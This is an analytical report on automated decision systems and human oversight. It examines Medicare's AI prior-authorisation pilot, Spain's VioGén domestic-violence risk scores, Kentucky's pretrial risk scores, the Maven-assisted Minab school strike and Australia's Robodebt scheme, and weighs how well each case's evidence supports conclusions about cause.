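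Each state has one contractor, whose software compares the doctor's paperwork with Medicare's existing coverage rules. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* explains that only a licensed clinician can recommend refusing payment, a safeguard that some state bills would impose on private insurers. But critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* say that clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to the software. Laboratory evidence on automation bias makes this plausible, but it has not been tested in the Medicare pilot.

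Contractors receive a percentage of the money that Medicare saves when their reviews prevent wasteful care. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they'll lose out on care* (2026) reports that Medicare will also penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. The penalties may do little to offset the incentive to refuse care if few patients appeal. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed only about 12 per cent of refusals in 2023, and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals.

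The best evidence so far is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises. They compared how treatment changed in the six states and elsewhere between the two years before the launch and the first six months after it. Steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to other states, and the other listed treatments by 19.5 per cent. Treatments that did not need approval did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

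In a statement quoted by HealthDay, Neprash said that she and Barnett cannot yet tell whether patients needed the treatments they missed. The fall could also include treatments that were only postponed or that doctors stopped requesting because the paperwork took too long. The study compared states with and without the whole approval process, so it cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of requiring approval.

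Patients and doctors have described delays and refusals. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, said he spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one injection for his back. An executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that requests took two weeks, although the target was 72 hours. In Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, a doctor in Washington said that several patients with severe incontinence had been refused nerve stimulators. These accounts do not establish how common such delays and refusals were.

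Government records support some of the complaints. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained about 1,800 pages by suing for access. They show that within three months Medicare had asked at least four of the six contractors for explanations or plans to correct problems, which included slow responses and technical failures. In Texas, officials and the contractor estimated that 62 per cent of requests were approved on the first attempt. Not all of the other 38 per cent were final refusals, since a doctor can add missing paperwork and try again.

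Abe Sutton, who runs the Medicare office in charge of the programme, says it "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". Officials do have a problem to solve, because Medicare's average payment for a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, and these products made up 83 per cent of spending on the listed treatments. This is a stronger reason to review skin substitutes than to review back injections, which account for far less of the spending.

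Nobody has reported a measured increase in deaths or serious injuries from WISeR. The programme excludes emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay, so the more likely harms are prolonged pain and disability, which billing records will not show. Medicare could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals without seeing the software's recommendation, and follow up the patients who went untreated.

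## Risk scores that police and judges must use

Spanish police must use software to score the risk to every woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. Since 2011, judges in Kentucky have had to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Spanish officers have nearly always kept the software's result, while Kentucky judges have often gone against the recommendation that comes with the score.

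### From questionnaire to protection

To use VioGén, an officer interviews the woman, looks at police records and other evidence, and then answers a list of yes-or-no questions. The 2019 version had 35 questions, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). They include whether threats have escalated in the past six months, whether the man abuses drugs or alcohol, and whether the woman has told him she wants to leave.

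The software gives each answer a weight and adds up the weights. For an earlier version, researchers checked which of 3,907 women who had reported violence in autumn 2015 reported another attack by the end of April 2016. They built the formula on 60 per cent of these cases and tested it on the rest. They also doubled the weight of most warning signs for homicide, such as death threats. A total of 9.353 or less meant no appreciable risk, and a total above 45.284 meant extreme risk.

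Each level brings a different amount of protection. The table takes the deadlines and caseload for the 2019 version from Eticas, and the protection at each level from the New York Times investigation that The Star republished.

| Level | Police protection | Next assessment | Share of active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Round-the-clock surveillance | Within 72 hours | 0.02% |
| High | Patrols near her home, tracking of the man's movements, access to a shelter | Within 7 days | 0.83% |
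| Medium | Fewer measures than at high risk | Every 30 days | 12.02% |
| Low | Mainly follow-up calls | Every 60 days | 41.82% |
| No appreciable risk | Mainly follow-up calls | – | 45.30% |

A new incident triggers another assessment regardless of the date. Since 2019, the software has also separately calculated the risk that the man will kill the woman. If that risk is high, the software adds a notice to the file recommending that the judge and prosecutor seek an expert evaluation.

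### What the police protocol requires

The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) requires police to use the system. They must search it for earlier cases, use its forms every time, and apply the protection measures for the resulting risk level. They must assess the woman even if she makes no formal complaint. An officer, never the woman, must complete the form, and only once the officer has enough information and has checked it against other sources.

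The protocol is less strict about how officers check the woman's account. They must "try" to compare it with those of the man, witnesses and relatives, and keep "don't know" answers to a minimum. Officers must pass training in data protection, and police forces must keep proof that each one did. For risk assessment, the order only requires forces to include the new rules in their training plans.

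The officer makes the final decision but, as Eticas notes, can only raise the level. The 2025 order also made "low" the lowest level by abolishing "no appreciable risk", partly because some women rated at that level were later seriously attacked.

### The 95 per cent figure

The best-known statistic about VioGén, that officers keep the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases, is more than a decade old. Eticas traces it to a doctoral thesis that J. Zurita Bayona submitted to the Autonomous University of Madrid in 2014. The ministry has since revised the questionnaire and replaced the platform. Officials still gave the New York Times a figure of about 95 per cent in 2024, which could mean that officers' behaviour had barely changed or that nobody had measured it again.

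An acceptance rate cannot distinguish careful agreement from rubber-stamping. A better clue comes from a 2020 article by Estévez Mendoza, cited by Eticas, which reported that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. Extra work doesn't make a score more accurate, so the increased reliance looks like thin oversight, although Eticas had no data on how this affected the women.

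Lobna Hemid's case shows how checking can fail. When she reported her husband in January 2022, she was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home, according to a police report seen by the New York Times. Her neighbours said that police never interviewed them. Staff at her children's school, who had noticed signs of trouble, said the same. The officers accepted the software's low score. Without those interviews, a more sceptical officer would have had little evidence to question it, so the failure began before anyone saw the score.

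In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. They interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her. The judge could have corrected the police assessment but relied on it, so neither the police nor the judge caught the error.

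### What the counts of deaths and attacks can show

Between 2007, when VioGén began, and 2024, current or former partners killed 990 women in Spain. Police had assessed 247 of them. The ministry would not disclose those women's scores, so the New York Times used reports that a judicial agency published in most years from 2010 to 2022. The reports included scores for 98 murdered women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk.

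Most women are in those two levels, so the count alone does not show that the score is useless. In 2024 the two levels accounted for 83 per cent of active cases. If that share had been the same throughout, women rated medium or higher were killed at nearly four times the rate of the others, despite getting more protection. This estimate is rough, since the 98 women may not be typical of all 247, but it suggests that the score carries information about who is in danger.

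A "low" rating can also be misleading. According to the ministry, about 14 per cent of women rated at low risk, and 8 per cent of those at negligible risk, reported being harmed again. The police manual, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), describes an assessment as an estimate to help professionals decide, not a prediction of the future. Hemid's brother-in-law said her lawyer treated it as closer to a final decision, telling him when he asked for help that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score".

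The ministry defends VioGén with its own figures, according to which repeat attacks have fallen from about 40 per cent of cases to about 15 per cent since 2007, and only 0.03 per cent of the 814,000 women who reported violence were later killed.

The fall in repeat attacks could be partly or wholly due to a change in which cases police record. Suppose 100 cases once led to 40 repeat attacks, and police then began registering 167 milder cases that led to none. The rate would fall from 40 to 15 per cent without anyone preventing an attack. A repeat attack also counts only if the woman reports it, and women whom the police failed the first time may not report again. Spain's courts and victim services also changed over the same years.

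There is no figure to compare the death rate with. Most men who attack their partners never kill them, so it would be tiny even if VioGén did nothing. Belén Crego, who runs the ministry's work on gender violence, points to a fall of more than 20 per cent in such killings since official statistics began, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026). But about three-quarters of the murdered women had never been in the system, so the fall in the national total could have other causes.

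To measure the effect of the mandate, researchers would need to know what would have happened to similar women whose police did not have to use the score. The ministry left Catalonia and the Basque Country out of VioGén, but those regions differ from the rest of Spain in other ways. Researchers cited by Eticas argue that legal, ethical and social objections rule out a control group. Those objections are a good reason not to withhold protection from anyone, but the ministry could still introduce its next questionnaire to police districts in random order, while the remaining districts keep using the current one. This would show whether the new form was better than the old one, but not whether a compulsory score was better than none.

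### The Eticas audit

Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit with access to the system's data. When the ministry did not accept, Eticas audited the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived abuse. Eticas researchers interviewed 31 women, surveyed seven lawyers and analysed public records of women killed between 2009 and 2019.

More than 80 per cent of the women reported problems with the questionnaire. Some had to answer while still in shock, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. About a third never learned their score. One woman said that police in her city refused to take her complaint and told her to go back to her own country, but in another city she got a high risk score. These accounts are good evidence that bad information can enter the system. However, the interviewees came through a campaigning network,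 and Eticas accepts that they do not represent all victims.

The analysis of deaths is weaker. Eticas found 126 murdered women who had gone to the police, but it could not see their scores. It assumed that VioGén had missed the danger to the 71 who had no protection order and recognised the danger to the 55 who had one. But judges grant those orders and can disagree with the score. Hemid obtained a restraining order despite her low rating, so this method would have counted her case as one the software got right.

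Eticas also concludes that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children. Of the 21 murdered women without children, six had protection orders, compared with 48 of the 100 who had children. At the same rate, about ten of the 21 would have had one. A difference of four women could easily be due to chance, and could also reflect judges' decisions. Only the ministry has the records to settle the question.

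The most important finding is that VioGén's designers set the cut-offs between risk levels partly according to the resources available for protection. Eticas quotes this explanation from the thesis of Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create the system, and infers that VioGén "only gives the number of 'extreme' risk scores it can afford". The cut-offs do not move as the system runs, so the software does not ration protection from day to day. The number of women at medium risk or above also rose from about 3,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2021. Still, the designers drew the line between women who would get patrols and women who would mostly get phone calls partly to fit a budget, so a "low" rating has always reflected resources as well as danger.

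### Score, reviewer or supply of protection

The ministry presented VioGén-2 in January 2025, and Crego has called the change "very positive" because the new platform is faster. The platform did not reduce the workload. *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) reports 106,992 active cases in late November 2026, 54 per cent more than at the end of 2021. The higher total of 111,166 in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026) includes cases in a last period of monitoring before police close them. Some of the growth is deliberate, because police now open a case even when the woman makes no complaint. These make up 25 to 30 per cent of new cases, according to El País's *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026).

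The questionnaire is about to change again. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported on 3 December that the ministry was finishing a new protocol after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings. Spain has a caretaker government, so the next government will have to bring the protocol into force. In January officials had told El País that they planned to add four factors: attempted strangulation, digital violence, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill the couple's children. They also expected to drop questions that no longer predict violence.

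López Ossorio described strangulation as the main indicator of lethal violence in cases where there has already been physical violence. Escarraman had told police that her husband choked her, ten years before the ministry planned to add strangulation to the questionnaire. A better questionnaire might have given her a higher score.

Even a better score has limits, though, because killings are so rare. In the developers' own study, the homicide scale flagged 84 per cent of the women who were killed and 40 per cent of those who were not. The ministry's figure of 0.03 per cent implies 30 killings among 100,000 women. At the same accuracy, the scale would flag 25 of those 30 women, but also about 40,000 who would not be killed. Police could not protect all of them round the clock, so someone would still have to choose among them.

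Officers could make that choice better with more time and training. Only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers who worked on VioGén cases specialised in gender violence, according to a 2021 press report that Eticas cites. A woman called Luz told the New York Times that police repeatedly rated her at low risk because she was too frightened and ashamed to tell them everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, the same software had the right information and rated her at extreme risk, and she got protection day and night.

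However, if officers raised more scores without more staff, they would have to spread the same patrols over more women. Francisco Javier Curto, a Civil Guard commander in Seville, said that about 20 new cases arrive each day and that his force could not protect every victim. Even women the authorities recognise as being in danger may not be safe. Hemid's husband moved to within 500 metres of her home despite the restraining order. Elia reports that eight murdered women had such orders when they died, and La Voz de Galicia describes faulty tracking bracelets, overloaded courts and months-long waits for support.

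A shortage of protection therefore seems to be the main obstacle to keeping women safe, at least those whom the police already know to be in danger. This evidence is incomplete, because records of murdered women leave out everyone whom a patrol or a restraining order saved. Better interviews would probably do more for women like Luz, whose risk is high but hidden. Neither more protection nor better interviews would reach the majority of murdered women, who never went to the police. Eticas cites a national survey in which only 21.7 per cent of women who had suffered such violence had reported it.

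### Kentucky's judges

Kentucky has used some kind of risk score in pretrial release decisions since the 1970s, but did not require judges to consider it until 2011, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which summarises research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. The score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. For people with low or moderate scores, the 2011 law also made release without a cash payment the default, though judges could depart from it if they gave a reason.

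Stevenson, a law professor and economist, studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Kentucky had risk scores before the law required judges to use them, so her study comes closer to testing the effect of the requirement than anything published about VioGén. She found that judges changed how they set bail when the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The change faded as judges returned to their old habits.

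If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90 per cent of defendants would have gone free without a cash payment at the first bail decision, but only 29 per cent did. The American Constitution Society reports that many judges also ignored the recommendations in Virginia, which adopted risk scores statewide in 2002.

Missed court dates and new crimes both increased in Kentucky, as expected if more people are free before trial. But supporters of risk scores had promised that judges could release more people without more crime, by better identifying which defendants were dangerous and changing whom they detained. Stevenson's results show no sign that this happened. They don't prove that the score was inaccurate, because judges so often didn't follow it. The law also changed drug sentences and other parts of criminal justice, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the score.

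The judges gave the recommendations some weight. The economist Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations changed but the predictions given to judges stayed the same. The recommendations affected judges' decisions even though they contained no new information about the defendant. A recommendation may protect judges from blame, since they can point to official advice if someone they release commits a crime.

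### Why a similar duty led to opposite results

Blame may explain much of the difference between Spain and Kentucky. Kentucky elects its judges, and the law's default was usually release. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, everyone can see which judge made the decision, but nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. A judge who worries about blame therefore has reason to override a low score.

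A Spanish police officer who leaves a low score unchanged can say that the software produced it, while raising it commits colleagues to patrols they may not have time for. Officers also work in a hierarchy and may have little experience of domestic violence, whereas judges are used to deciding alone. Spain's rules also make officers appear more deferential to the software, because officers who think a score is too high can add comments to the file but cannot lower the score.

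The two rates measure slightly different things. When a Spanish officer accepts a level of risk, the protection follows automatically, but a Kentucky judge can agree that a defendant is low risk and still demand money for release. Some apparent distrust of the score may therefore be disagreement with the policy attached to it. The countries, professions and decisions also differ, so the comparison cannot establish which feature caused the difference in behaviour.

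These cases show that the wording of a mandate is a poor guide to its effects. When judges mostly ignore a score, its accuracy makes little difference. When police accept nearly every result, women's safety depends far more on the questionnaire and the interview it is based on. The Colorado child-protection teams were not required to use their score, yet they relied on it more than the judges but less than the police.

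## Official investigations of the Minab school strike and Robodebt

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Military staff had used Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to prepare the attack, and Pentagon investigators have examined how much the staff relied on it. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple formula to claim money back from people on benefits, and a public inquiry later linked it to suicides. Automation was one of several failures in both cases.

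### The unpublished inquiry into Minab

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Minab school strike. An Air Force general from outside Central Command, which ran the operation, submitted them in April, and Central Command has kept them under review since. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials who described the inquiry to reporters. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times in September. The officials chose what to reveal, and nobody outside the military can check their account against the findings.

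In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff they planned to hold the report on the Minab strike until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. More than three weeks after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released it (ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026)). A clause in the House defence bill would give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. But in October the Pentagon was still calling the investigation "ongoing", and the 30 days would not start until it said the work was complete.

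Death counts range from 156 to nearly 200. In March Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 deaths, but Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* noted that nobody else had confirmed this. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives 168 as the total. The same article cites a later count by the local prosecutor, which is the most detailed. It puts the dead at 156, including 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls). The American officials spoke of at least 123 children, three more than the prosecutor's count of pupils, and the extra three may be pupils whose remains searchers never found.

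### How the school stayed on a target list

The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 a wall separated the school from the compound and the school had its own entrances. By 2018 it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An image from 1 December 2025, three months before the attack, shows people in front of the building, according to *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The American targeting database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

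At least one American intelligence analyst had noticed the change and in 2019 entered a remark about the site in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database.

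The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the database could not meet current needs. Its more automated replacement is years late. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source, even for the list of places that US forces must not attack. Correcting MIDB takes a lot of work. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there.

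The analyst's remark shows that someone in 2019 had the time, skill and information to see that the record was wrong, but no way to get the correction to the people choosing targets.

### Maven's part in the attack

Before the attack, staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data. Officials said it now sits between the first intelligence inputs and later reviews, which have traditionally involved lawyers, commanders and launch crews.

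Staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each one served the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes. That was the time spent preparing lists, so it doesn't mean that a commander approved the school in a few minutes. Officials haven't said whether an algorithm ranked the school highly or Maven simply carried it over from the database.

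Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why. If they did expect this, their mistake resembles that of the students in Skitka's flight simulator, who missed events when the automated aid did not alert them. People who believe software has checked a record's age have little reason to check it themselves.

### The civilian-harm staff

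A US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021 because American forces had misidentified their target. The Biden administration then built up teams to map the civilians near a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Hegseth dismantled most of them. He cut the staff of several teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

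Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review had become routine in recent years, though no rule required it. The officials blamed the omission on both the cuts and a decision not to involve the remaining staff in planning.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a proper check took 15 minutes per target, which is probably optimistic, 1,000 checks would take 250 hours. That is about three long days of work for ten people, or more than six working weeks for one person.

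Even a full team might not have saved the school, because the database entry described a military facility. A reviewer who opened a recent satellite image would have had a good chance of noticing the painted walls and the pitch, so the staff cuts mattered most if the lost staff would have checked recent images.

### Competing explanations

Of the possible causes of the Minab strike, bad data has the strongest evidence. Satellite images confirm that the site had changed, and sources for several news organisations agree that the targeting record had not been updated. The strike would probably not have happened if the record had been correct.

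Bad data can also cause such a strike without any AI, so the Minab strike could have happened even if people had planned it entirely by hand. In May 1999, American bombers meant to destroy a Yugoslav arms agency but hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to check targets did not contain the embassy's correct location and that no stage of review had caught the mistake.

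The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets and made the bad record more dangerous. According to two sources in a CNN report relayed by The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons’ Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn*, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date, and approved the strikes for "expediency". If this is right, better warnings in Maven might have made little difference, because commanders had already disregarded the existing ones.

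Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", and Central Command did vet targets before the war. Either the school was among them and the military carried out a suitable check badly, or someone decided that a first-day target could go without vetting. Only the unpublished report is likely to show which happened.

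The claim that staff relied too much on AI has weaker evidence, mainly the officials' description of what some colleagues expected from Maven. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often form their own ideas of what such tools will do. Palantir's and the officials' accounts could both be true, because people may have trusted Maven to do something it was not designed for even if it worked as designed.

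After the strike, Palantir added checks to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the checks had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon began a similar effort with AI agents in June. Targeting experts had suggested comparing the Pentagon's records with public sources such as Google Maps, where a school might be labelled.

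These checks could help, and it seems they could have been built earlier. But their accuracy is unknown without the number of anomalies or the number of bad records they missed. Before the strike, some staff wrongly expected Maven to catch stale intelligence. They now have a better reason to expect this, and may look less closely themselves.

The fact that a human made the final decision does not rule out AI as a contributing cause. Pentagon doctrine makes commanders responsible for choosing to strike, and no published account suggests that Maven launched anything, but this does not explain why the commander believed the school was a naval base. Focusing on the final decision also risks placing all the blame on the last officer in a long process. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes (Cohen, 2026, *US military hasn’t conducted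 standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

The explanations are compatible. The wrong record put the school at risk, and haste, misplaced trust in software and missing staff each removed a chance to prevent the strike. How much each contributed is much harder to judge. The officials who spoke to reporters may have had reasons to stress some causes over others, since old databases and software suppliers are easier to criticise than a superior's order to hurry.

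Maven may also have raised the number of errors without making any single target more likely to be wrong. Suppose one record in 200 is wrong and nobody catches it. A staff that can prepare 200 targets in the time available will hit about one wrong place, and a staff that can prepare 1,000 will hit about five. An error rate per target would not show this added harm from speed. Supporters of speed could argue that a heavier first strike might shorten a war and save lives overall, but nobody can yet test that claim for Iran.

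### The UN mission's findings

A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council published its own findings on 17 September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), from the campaigning site YAC News, quotes a passage describing the school building as "the intended point of impact", which means the missiles did not go astray. The first missile struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first strike.

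The mission also reported that the US had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it properly (The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The American officials emphasized the building's old classification more. Both accounts could be true if analysts placed the commander at what they thought was a base.

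The mission concluded that the failure was worse than negligence because the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and recklessly went ahead. This is a much stronger claim than that staff trusted old data. It depends on what particular people knew, but the mission's evidence came mainly from outside the American targeting process. Its investigators used satellite images, videos, analysis of the weapons and interviews with 73 people, though the interviews were for the whole report, which also covered Iran's repression of protesters. That evidence is good for establishing what hit the school and what a basic check would have revealed, but weaker for establishing what an officer at Central Command saw on a screen.

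The lawyer Gabor Rona wrote in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The mission's report is also not binding (Hindustan Times). The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the damage to an American attack in testimony to Congress in May. President Trump said in July that he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

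### Whether a mandate played a part

The March memo that gave Maven a permanent place in the defence budget cannot have caused the strike, because Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed it nine days afterwards. Hegseth's January strategy came seven weeks before the attack, so it could have added to the pressure to use AI, but the officials do not blame it in their published accounts. No one has reported an order that required Central Command to prepare its target lists in Maven.

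Staff may still have had little choice but to use Maven, since it was central to the process and the timetable would have been hard to meet by hand. That would amount to a mandate in practice, but Minab is better evidence about thin oversight than about required use.

The order of events bears on how the Pentagon weighed the risk. According to Cohen, two stages of damage assessment had pointed to American responsibility within a week of the strike, so the evidence existed before Feinberg signed his memo. It is not known whether he had seen it. The new checks in Maven came later, and there has been no publicly known change in the number of civilian harm specialists at Central Command.

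### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt used much simpler software, which followed fixed rules and involved no machine learning. From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures did not match, the software could calculate a debt.

The central fault was a method called income averaging. A person's benefit depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records generally gave a total for a longer period, often the whole year. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

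Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 in a fortnight. (The rates are invented to keep the sums simple.) She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| For each fortnight on benefits | True figures | Averaged figures |
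|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate a debt of A$5,850 when she owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same income every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

Before the scheme, staff usually treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They could ask the employer for payslips and work out the true figures, and they completed about 20,000 such reviews a year. Under the automated scheme, the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and people had to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they could not, or did not reply, the software used the average. Some people never saw the first letter because it went to an old address.

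The department had in effect left human oversight to the people accused of owing money. They had a strong motive to find the error, but they often lacked the records and might not have known how the software had calculated their debts. The oversight was thin even though any officer with a set of payslips could have found and corrected the mistake with a calculator.

### Warnings and findings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law, which required income to be assessed for each fortnight. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention that the law would need to change. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that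 level, so few other people could learn of the rulings and use the same argument.

In 2018 a law firm gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and officials never had it finalised. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the royal commission that followed. Her *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects that finding.

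The mothers of two young men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Holmes was confident that there had been other such deaths, but the agency that ran the scheme could not provide a number. The department told the Senate that 2,030 people died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving one of its letters. This figure, which is sometimes cited in public debate, counts deaths from every cause, including illness and old age, so it cannot be used as an estimate of the deaths that Robodebt caused.

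The financial harm from Robodebt is much easier to count. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, in addition to refunds. He said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. After the royal commission uncovered more evidence of what officials had known, the claimants' lawyers sought to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

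Findings against individuals came slowly. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. In February 2025 the commission announced it would investigate them after all.

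### What each inquiry could establish about cause

Holmes could compel ministers and officials to give evidence and hand over documents. She held public hearings and published her reasons, so others can check them. The formula was also simple enough for anyone to recalculate a debt by hand from payslips. It is therefore about as certain as it can be that the software caused the false debts. The link between a debt and a suicide is less certain because it depends on the circumstances of each person's life, which in most cases nobody has examined.

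The Minab investigator could interview the service members involved, but the report went to the commander whose forces had carried out the strike. Sources told CNN that only a handful of officers may see the details. As of early July, military leaders had also not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage. Without that stage, outsiders have one fewer source for checking the investigation's findings.

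Investigators would need Maven's logs to work out how much it mattered, since these might show what staff opened and for how long. They could also rebuild the target list from the same data without Maven's recommendations and see whether the school still appeared near the top. If it did, the database and the timetable would explain most of the disaster; if not, Maven's recommendation would look much more important.

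Robodebt needs no such reconstruction, because the faulty step was part of the rule. Officers had handled the same kind of mismatch before the scheme, which allows a rough comparison. They were more accurate, but they reviewed far fewer cases and must have missed some real overpayments. Under the mandate, the department therefore probably recovered some money that people did owe, although it could not distinguish those people from the rest with the method it used.

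Studying only disasters can also make a common feature look like a cause. Suppose 100 organisations use similar software, 90 with thin oversight and ten with good oversight. One in ten of each group suffers a disaster. Investigators would look into ten disasters and find thin oversight in nine. They might well blame the thin oversight, although the risk was the same in both groups.

The evidence on Minab lacks a comparison with the other targets on the list. The Pentagon could take a random sample of the sites it struck or considered on the first day and check how many records were out of date and how many of those errors someone caught. If reviewers had removed dozens of schools and clinics, Minab would be a rare failure of the process, but if they had removed none, the other strikes would need investigating too. More than 70 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in October about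 what they called a pattern of civilian casualties in Iran, but such a pattern is little evidence of how often the checks succeeded.

This bias has less effect on the evidence about money in Robodebt, because the court and the commission examined the whole scheme, not just its worst cases. It has more effect on the evidence about suicides, because the commission mostly learned of those whose families came forward. Researchers could link the department's letters to death records and compare death rates between people who received a letter and similar people on benefits who did not. That would give a first estimate of the excess deaths, though people with irregular work were more likely to get a letter and may already have been at higher risk.

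## Whether rules that require human oversight work

Commanders were responsible for choosing the target at Minab, and Australian officials could have corrected any Robodebt calculation by hand, but neither safeguard prevented the harm. Lawmakers still usually respond to a risky automated system by requiring a person to oversee it. Most of these rules specify who must be able to intervene, but not how much time that person gets, what evidence they must examine or how many errors are acceptable.

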